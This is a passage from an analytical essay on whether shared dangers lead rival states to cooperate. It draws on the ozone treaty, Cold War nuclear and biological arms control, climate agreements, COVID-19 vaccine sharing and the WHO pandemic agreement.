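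In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source using stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. They used weather models to trace the air back to its origin. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because few stations were close enough to other industrial regions.

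China inspected its foam industry and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. Montzka and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the damage to the ozone layer would be limited if the improvement lasted.

Governments may have had no incentive to defect from the treaty, as Sunstein had written, but a foam factory can save money by cheating even if its country gains from compliance. The violations went on for about six years before anyone published evidence of them. Once scientists had found the source, the problem shrank quickly. They did not need to enter any factories, so the Chinese government did not have to reveal anything else about its industry. Coe and Vaynman's theory favours this kind of checking from a distance.

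Monitoring works only where there are enough instruments. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's parties could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, which they need most in the global South, or on measures against illegal trade. They also discussed a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of the gas HFC-23. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

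### How well the ozone layer is recovering

The latest full scientific assessment, published in 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

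The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and said that recovery was still on track. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

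An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Countries did not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. According to *Repair delayed* (2026), Down To Earth's summary of their results, this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent of the chemicals escape. At current rates, the emissions would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That implies recovery around 2066 without the delay. The UN assessment gives 2040, so the two evidently measure recovery differently.

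### Rivals without a race

Countries were not racing to use CFCs. Emitting them first gave no country a lasting advantage, and a country that stopped did not become vulnerable to one that continued. Producers did compete commercially, and European producers gained ground after the American aerosol ban. But the United States passed the ban despite this rivalry and still expected a large net benefit. The only race began after the treaty, when companies competed to sell substitutes. As in other races, being first was valuable, but here moving faster helped protect the ozone layer.

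The treaty is also weaker evidence that rival powers will cooperate than its long list of members suggests. The hardest bargaining was between the United States and its European allies. The Soviet Union opposed controls at first but signed before the end of 1987. Neither superpower's security depended on CFCs, so each could tolerate some cheating by the other more easily than it could with weapons. The cuts were worth making for most industrial countries whatever others did, but not for many poorer countries. The treaty dealt with that free-riding problem through later deadlines, payments and trade restrictions.

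### How dangerous ozone loss seemed

Negotiators in 1987 did not generally think human survival was at stake. EPA forecast five million American deaths, but over nearly 180 years. Some officials did worry about a global catastrophe, and American diplomats had warned of one in 1985 without much success. Benedick said that environmental groups generally avoided talk of apocalypse during the 1980s, and that he told his delegation never to exaggerate the science because opponents could easily have attacked exaggerated claims.

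When governments agreed to the first cuts, they thought they were preventing cancer, cataracts and damage to crops, at a price they could easily afford. The danger was greater than most of them knew. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell told Axios, in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), that if emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s, almost the entire ozone layer would have been gone by the middle of this century.

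## Nuclear and biological arms agreements

Unlike the countries that negotiated the ozone treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union were in a race, which lasted more than forty years. American officials warned as early as 1946 that nuclear weapons could destroy the world, and Soviet leaders were saying the same by the 1960s. Yet talks failed in 1946 and 1983 and succeeded in 1963, 1972 and 1987, so recognising the danger can't by itself explain when the rivals agreed. Fear may still have changed policy when it was strongest, and the crises of 1962 and 1983 are the obvious cases to examine.

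### The Baruch Plan

American officials expected an arms race before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, they thought only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could provide security. Their idea led to the plan that Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

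Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. It could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its own bombs. It had nine in the summer of 1946. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) called the plan revolutionary. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the delegates to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". But he did not expect fear to be enough, and said that the terror of a weapon had never stopped people from using it.

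Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying all atomic bombs before setting up controls. Each order left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their monopoly and trust Joseph Stalin not to build a bomb in secret, which he was already trying to do. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

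Soviet records suggest that putting its steps in a better order would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin preferred having a bomb to a world where nobody had one, the two countries were not in a trust game, and no assurance about American intentions would have stopped him.

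### The missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The arms race had helped cause the crisis. The Americans had about eight times as many warheads and far more missiles that could cross an ocean, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hoped that shorter-range missiles in Cuba would make up some of the difference. President John F. Kennedy later told an aide that the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

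The leaders' letters are good evidence that the crisis affected them. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy wrote that they should give priority to a nuclear test ban and to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In December Khrushchev replied that the time had come to end tests, and offered to let foreign inspectors visit Soviet territory two or three times a year. The Soviet Union had long treated such visits as spying.

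The first result of the Cuban missile crisis was the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up. Some messages had taken half a day to arrive during the crisis. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled sending urgent cables through Western Union, which sent a bicycle messenger to collect them. A hotline was about the easiest agreement for two frightened rivals to make, because it gives neither side an advantage and each side wants it whatever else the other does.

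A test ban was harder to negotiate. The Americans first wanted eight to ten inspections a year and then seven, while Khrushchev would not accept more than three. Inspections mattered only for underground tests, which were difficult to tell apart from earthquakes. Each side could detect explosions in the air from a distance. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Fear may have led the leaders to resume negotiations, but their ability to verify a ban determined which tests the treaty covered.

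They also had reasons to sign that had little to do with Cuba. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, after fallout from large explosions alarmed the public and parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk. Fallout harmed a country's own people, so a government gained something by ending its own tests in the air, much as the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs alone. Both countries had just finished large test series, and 1962 had more nuclear tests than any other year. Kennedy also hoped to stop China from getting the bomb and sent his negotiator to sound out Khrushchev about it. China refused to sign and tested a bomb the next year.

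The treaty did little to slow the race. The two countries carried out more than a thousand further tests underground, and the Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled in the ten years after the crisis.

### Keeping other countries out

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they could obtain nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The countries that already had nuclear weapons promised only to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race.

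The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though they were enemies and the Vietnam War was under way. But neither had to give up any weapons, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

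### Limits that satellites could check

By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 long-range missiles on land, and the United States had 1,054. That May, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against missiles to two small sites, later reduced to one. An interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

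Limiting missile defences can make rivals safer by removing a reason to build more missiles. If one side could shoot down half the missiles aimed at it, the other would have to double its force to pose the same threat, and both would have spent a fortune to end up where they began. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put a similar case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin was indignant that anybody would object to a defence. His government changed its mind after the United States began building its own system, largely because Soviet leaders expected the American system to be better than theirs and feared losing the race.

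Satellites made the agreements possible because they let each side monitor the other without sending inspectors, whose visits might reveal how to attack a base. The United States had photographed Soviet missile sites from space since 1960, and the Soviet Union soon had its own satellites. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring.

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three. It eventually deployed 550 of them, raising the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles that carried up to ten warheads each.

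### A ban without inspectors

Also in 1972, the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

The United States had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, under Nixon. It did so partly because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly needed them. Biological weapons are also cheap, so poorer countries might have learned from American research how to make a weapon of mass destruction. On this reasoning, the United States was better off stopping whatever the Soviet Union did.

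Soviet leaders came to the opposite conclusion. Within about two years of signing, they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which the convention gave them no way to check.

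In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The American government suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. By the time of the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Ronald Reagan had sent Congress four reports in three years on Soviet breaches of various arms agreements. Outsiders learned the scale of the biological programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian investigators then mapped the victims' movements and found that, on one day in April 1979, most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

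Investigators traced the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk by mapping the narrow strip of cases downwind, which they could do only because there had been an accident. Investigators later used wind to trace illegal CFC-11 too, but factories released that gas for years, whereas a careful weapons laboratory releases nothing. Negotiators spent the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing trade secrets and defensive research. More than twenty years later, the convention still had no inspectors.

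The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest test of what rivals can achieve by agreeing about a danger without verifying compliance. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union used biological weapons against the other. The United States ended its programme, but for its own reasons, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the ban.

### The scare of 1983

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began aiming new SS-20 missiles at Western Europe. NATO, the Western alliance, prepared to respond by placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders believed could reach Moscow within minutes. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) recounts that in June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a former American ambassador that war might come through miscalculation, and called this danger the two countries' "common foe". Andropov was plainly describing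 a shared threat, but in November the first Pershings arrived, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks on limiting such missiles, according to the page for Reagan's *Diary Entry* of 23 November.

That month NATO also held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers practised ordering a nuclear attack. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The National Security Archive (2025), an American research group, published records suggesting that Soviet commanders were afraid. An American general reported that a Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reported that Reagan called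 the episode "really scary".

Miles used records from the Soviet Union's allies and interviews with former Soviet officials to argue that no such fear reached the country's leaders. An East German spy inside NATO saw no preparations for war. The Soviet side ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which it would have been unlikely to do if its leaders had feared an attack. At its next meeting, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters. Six weeks before the exercise, a Soviet satellite system had reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty dismissed it as a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

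Both accounts may be partly right, since commanders can put aircraft on alert while their political leaders worry about something else. Miles has the better evidence about the leaders, although the General Staff's archives remain closed. American intelligence was divided at the time. In May 1984 the CIA formally estimated that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, according to documents collected in Nate Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013). A month later, the agency's director pointed out that Soviet military moves had been expensive, which made the fear of war look more genuine.

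Reagan's diary shows that a vivid picture of nuclear war strengthened his support for the policy he already had. On 10 October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear weapons destroy a town in Kansas. His *Diary Entry* for that day records that the film left him "greatly depressed" and that he concluded America had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". On 18 November he attended a briefing on nuclear war plans, which he found "most sobering", and planned how to respond when the film aired. According to that day's *Diary Entry*, his administration would say that the film "shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

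Reagan expressed a new thought in the same diary entry, writing that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them no one intended to do it. Nate Jones shows that Reagan went further in June 1984, when he wrote "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and wanted to meet the Soviet leader to find out. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later remembered him as more dismissive of Soviet fears, but the diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time.

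Reagan had known for years that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. He now began to think that the Soviets might be arming out of fear, as Jervis argued in describing the security dilemma. This change in belief supports the belief version of the shared-threat hypothesis, even if Miles is right that Soviet leaders were calmer than Reagan supposed. It changed his willingness to talk more than his terms. The Pershing missiles stayed, and he did not meet a Soviet leader until November 1985.

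### How the INF Treaty came about

Soviet planners understood the danger of nuclear war long before their government acted on it. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies of a nuclear war in Europe, conducted in 1968 and 1972. Under official plans, armies would advance 150 kilometres a day. The studies found that they could not advance even 50, and that radiation would kill most of the soldiers. Communist doctrine still required victory, so planners continued to predict it. In the decade or so after the second study, the Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled.

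Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Some of its officers thought the Americans would never accept it, and that if they did, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional army. Gorbachev was more serious about abolition, and so was Reagan, to the dismay of his own officials. Nearly all of America's allies opposed it because they relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet army. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space.

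Gorbachev was very worried about the cost of the arms race. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes him telling the Politburo, shortly before he left for Reykjavik, that the country would lose a new round because the race was "already at the limit of our possibilities". He still distrusted the Americans after the summit, when he told colleagues that they hoped to exhaust the Soviet economy through the arms race, according to a record published by the National Security Archive.

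Until February 1987, the Soviet Union refused to sign an agreement on medium-range missiles unless the United States also accepted limits on space defence. Gorbachev dropped that condition after a memorandum from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him. Yakovlev's argument was mainly about American politics. He thought Reagan was weak and would soon leave office, so a big treaty on long-range weapons would be possible only if a smaller one came first. The minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* show Gromyko, by then the Soviet head of state, suggesting that they remove the SS-20 medium-range missiles from the package even though it would be "a step backwards".

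In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Gorbachev even gave up 239 new Oka missiles, which the Soviets had tested only to 400 kilometres. He managed this by keeping his chief of staff out of the room. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime". Soon afterwards a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister.

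Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, and some lived for years outside a factory gate in the rival's territory. Soviet negotiators were prepared to accept more intrusive inspections than the Americans wanted, which counts against Coe and Vaynman's theory that states refuse inspections for fear of being attacked, unless Gorbachev no longer feared an attack. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A total ban also made inspection easier, because any missile of the banned type was a violation and nobody had to count how many were left.

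Fear of nuclear war gave Gorbachev and Reagan a goal, and fear of the Pershing missiles, which Gorbachev called "a gun pressed to our temple", gave him a reason to start with those weapons. But Soviet leaders had known about the danger for years, and the Soviet economy was already struggling before 1985. The change was that Gorbachev was willing to make lopsided concessions and could overrule his generals. He could make those concessions because he had become less afraid of the United States, though he still feared nuclear weapons.

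### Warheads before and after the treaties

The American totals up to 1986 are official figures. The American total for 2025 and all the Soviet and Russian totals are outside estimates. The table leaves out retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1946** | Baruch Plan | 9 | 0 |
| **1962** | Cuban missile crisis | 25,500 | 3,300 |
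| **1968** | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29,600 | 9,400 |
| **1972** | SALT I and ABM Treaty | 26,500 | 14,500 |
| **1983** | Able Archer | 23,300 | 36,000 |
| **1986** | Year before the INF Treaty | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| **2025** | Last full year of New START | 3,700 | 4,300 |

The American stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before any treaty limited it, and then shrank as the armed forces retired older weapons. The Soviet stockpile kept growing after each agreement until 1986. The INF Treaty required the two sides to destroy missiles but allowed them to keep the warheads, so even this success had little direct effect on the number of warheads.

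The large fall in warhead counts came afterwards. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range weapons, and in the same year the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range ones without a treaty. By then the Soviet Union was collapsing and its rivalry with the United States was ending, but nuclear war was about as dangerous to humanity as it had been in 1983. The warhead counts are therefore better evidence that the end of a rivalry makes disarmament possible than that a shared danger ends a rivalry.

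The earlier treaties still stopped an expensive competition in missile defences, probably kept some countries from getting the bomb, and gave each side a clearer view of the other. Arsenals might also have been larger without them. The two superpowers never fought a nuclear war, and Miles argued that leaders everywhere knew it would be a disaster and that this shared understanding was crucial in preventing one. A government can be too frightened to use its weapons and still keep building them, because it loses nothing by avoiding war if its rival does the same, but it might lose something by falling behind in the race.

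### The end of the limits

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences against smaller countries. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned kind, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

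That left New START, signed in 2010, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. This was 74 per cent below the limit in the first START treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that President Donald Trump told a reporter it "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government apparently never replied. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on deploying their long-range weapons, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires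 As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

The American government wants a new agreement to include China, which had about 600 warheads in 2025, nearly twice as many as five years earlier. China has long refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. This problem is familiar from models of shifting power, in which a country that is catching up does not want to freeze its position and the leading countries do not want to bind themselves while it grows.

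On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called this useful but "woefully insufficient". Their three countries, along with Britain and France, had made the same declaration about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Kimball urged all five to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

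A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. A week before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict the use of AI in their nuclear arsenals. Like the hotline, this would not reduce the number of weapons any of them has. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it could become a starting point for limiting the weapons themselves, but that there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon (Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026)).

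## Climate, pandemics and comparisons across cases

American and Soviet leaders kept arming because each side feared the other as well as nuclear weapons. Climate change and pandemics give governments less reason to fear each other. A country can't win a war by emitting more carbon dioxide than its rival, and nearly every government has agreed in writing that both dangers threaten everyone. Yet governments have done far less about either than they said was necessary.

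### Three climate goals

The 1992 UN climate convention aimed to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level. Industrial countries said they would try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States missed that target, while Britain and Germany met it, helped by Britain's switch from coal to gas and the collapse of East German industry.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets to cut industrial countries' emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It required no cuts from developing countries, including China. A few months before the meeting, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it and later withdrew. The countries that stayed in generally met their targets, but world emissions kept rising.

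In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it, so joining commits a country to little, and almost every country joined.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goals every year. Its latest summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) republished, gives these cuts in world emissions from 2025 levels:

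| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **Current pledges, if countries keep them all** | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| **Path that keeps warming below 2°C** | 11% | 24% |
| **Path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100** | 18% | 45% |

In 2035 the pledges would leave emissions 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. The second gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the previous year's path. UNEP no longer thinks countries can stay near 1.5°C, so it now uses a looser path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then falls. That path relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether anyone can do that.

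World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. At those rates, they are now more than 50 per cent above their 1990 level. UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C and says action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

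### Why climate pledges fall short

UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at today's level raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. A country responsible for 1 per cent of emissions could stop emitting for five years and lower the peak by only 0.001°C, and a country responsible for a quarter would lower it by only 0.025°C. Either country would bear the whole cost of its cuts and share the benefit with everyone else. The United States, by contrast, expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Sunstein concluded that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, unlike the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, would have cost the United States far more than it gained.

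The temperature goals also differ from the known thresholds in laboratory games. UNEP notes that every extra fraction of a degree adds to the risk, both below and above 1.5°C. No government has reason to think that its own refusal to cooperate will be the one that causes the disaster.

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, and that UNEP partly blamed the withdrawal for an outlook worse than the previous year's.

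In November 2026 the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, ended two days late without its main political agreement. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries that blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and says a larger group then refused a text that left them out. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) blames the European Union for threatening to walk out, and says many developing countries would have accepted the text. The first account comes from an EU institution and the second from an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. Both describe talks that required consensus, so any determined minority could veto a decision. Countries did agree on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues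 despite final pact deadlock*.

The European Union has also begun charging importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them, which resembles the trade penalties in Barrett's theory. According to Chatterjee and Kung, developing countries found the Antalya text too weak on issues including the harm from this charge.

Recognising the danger has still had some effect. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, though 124 others added 7.2 billion. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP that year credited the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming. The agreement's effect is hard to separate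 from that of cheap solar panels, which manufacturers sell for profit. But panels became cheap partly because governments worried about the climate had subsidised them when they were expensive. Subsidising alternatives to fossil fuels may have done more to limit warming than setting targets.

### Competing for vaccines

In January 2021 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), said that at least 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine between them, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25.

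COVAX, a scheme governments set up to share vaccines fairly, was meant to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and were ahead in the queue. Italy stopped a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. India, home of COVAX's main supplier, halted exports when infections surged at home.

These governments knew that the virus threatened everyone, but doses were scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has 10 million doses left after vaccinating its older citizens. Giving the doses to healthy young adults at home would save 1,000 lives, and sending them to nurses and older people abroad would save 10,000. A government that cares only about saving lives will send them abroad if it values a foreign life at more than a tenth of a citizen's. It might also send them to reduce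 the chance of a dangerous new variant, but each government could leave that to others.

Miao and colleagues' experiments suggest a further difficulty, since people cooperated less with other groups when they saw a crisis as a threat to resources. The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage changes both the payoffs and what people worry about.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists cooperated much better than governments did. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators approved the first vaccines before the end of that year. Researchers gave up little by sharing the genome, and it helped every laboratory. Vaccine companies were racing each other, but developing a vaccine sooner protected people, provided it passed its safety trials.

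### A pandemic agreement without members

WHO's member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. In committee, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against it, and 11 had abstained. The United States took no part. The agreement gives WHO no power to punish a country that breaks it.

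As of December 2026, the Pandemic Agreement binds no country. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it takes effect only after 60 have ratified it. They missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. After two more weeks of talks in November, they repeated their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

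The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. A country that detects a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would make available up to a fifth of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, donating at least half of that.

Countries share pathogen samples before there are vaccines to share in return. By the time the vaccines exist, a rich country already has the samples it needs, and its own voters want the doses. This resembles the commitment problem between rising and declining powers. Concern about this led Indonesia to withhold bird flu samples around the start of 2007, after it learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford.

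In September, countries still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee the system (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). By November, a Brazilian ambassador at the talks saw considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) had reported that one of the agreement's architects was worried about further delay.

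### When rivals did work together

Bruce Jones's history of great-power cooperation includes several cases that turned out better. A few years after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet health officials began distributing smallpox vaccine through WHO. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, and within 15 years the campaign had all but eradicated it. Ending the disease saved lives in many countries without helping either superpower against the other. The two countries remained rivals, and the Soviet Union went on to develop smallpox as a weapon.

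Pirates off Somalia were a common enemy in the ordinary sense. From 2005 the American, European, Indian, Chinese and Russian navies worked against them, and Chinese and Russian ships coordinated with NATO. Each country was protecting its own trade, and chasing small pirate boats exposed few military secrets.

Jones recounts that during the 2008 financial crisis, Russia proposed that it and China act together to break the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency. China refused because it held large dollar reserves and sold much of what it made to Americans, so the damage would have hurt it too. The United States made nearly $5 trillion available to its own financial system and its allies. Interests mattered more than alliances in how countries responded to Washington's policy. China, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia largely agreed with it, while Britain, Canada and Germany opposed much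 of it.

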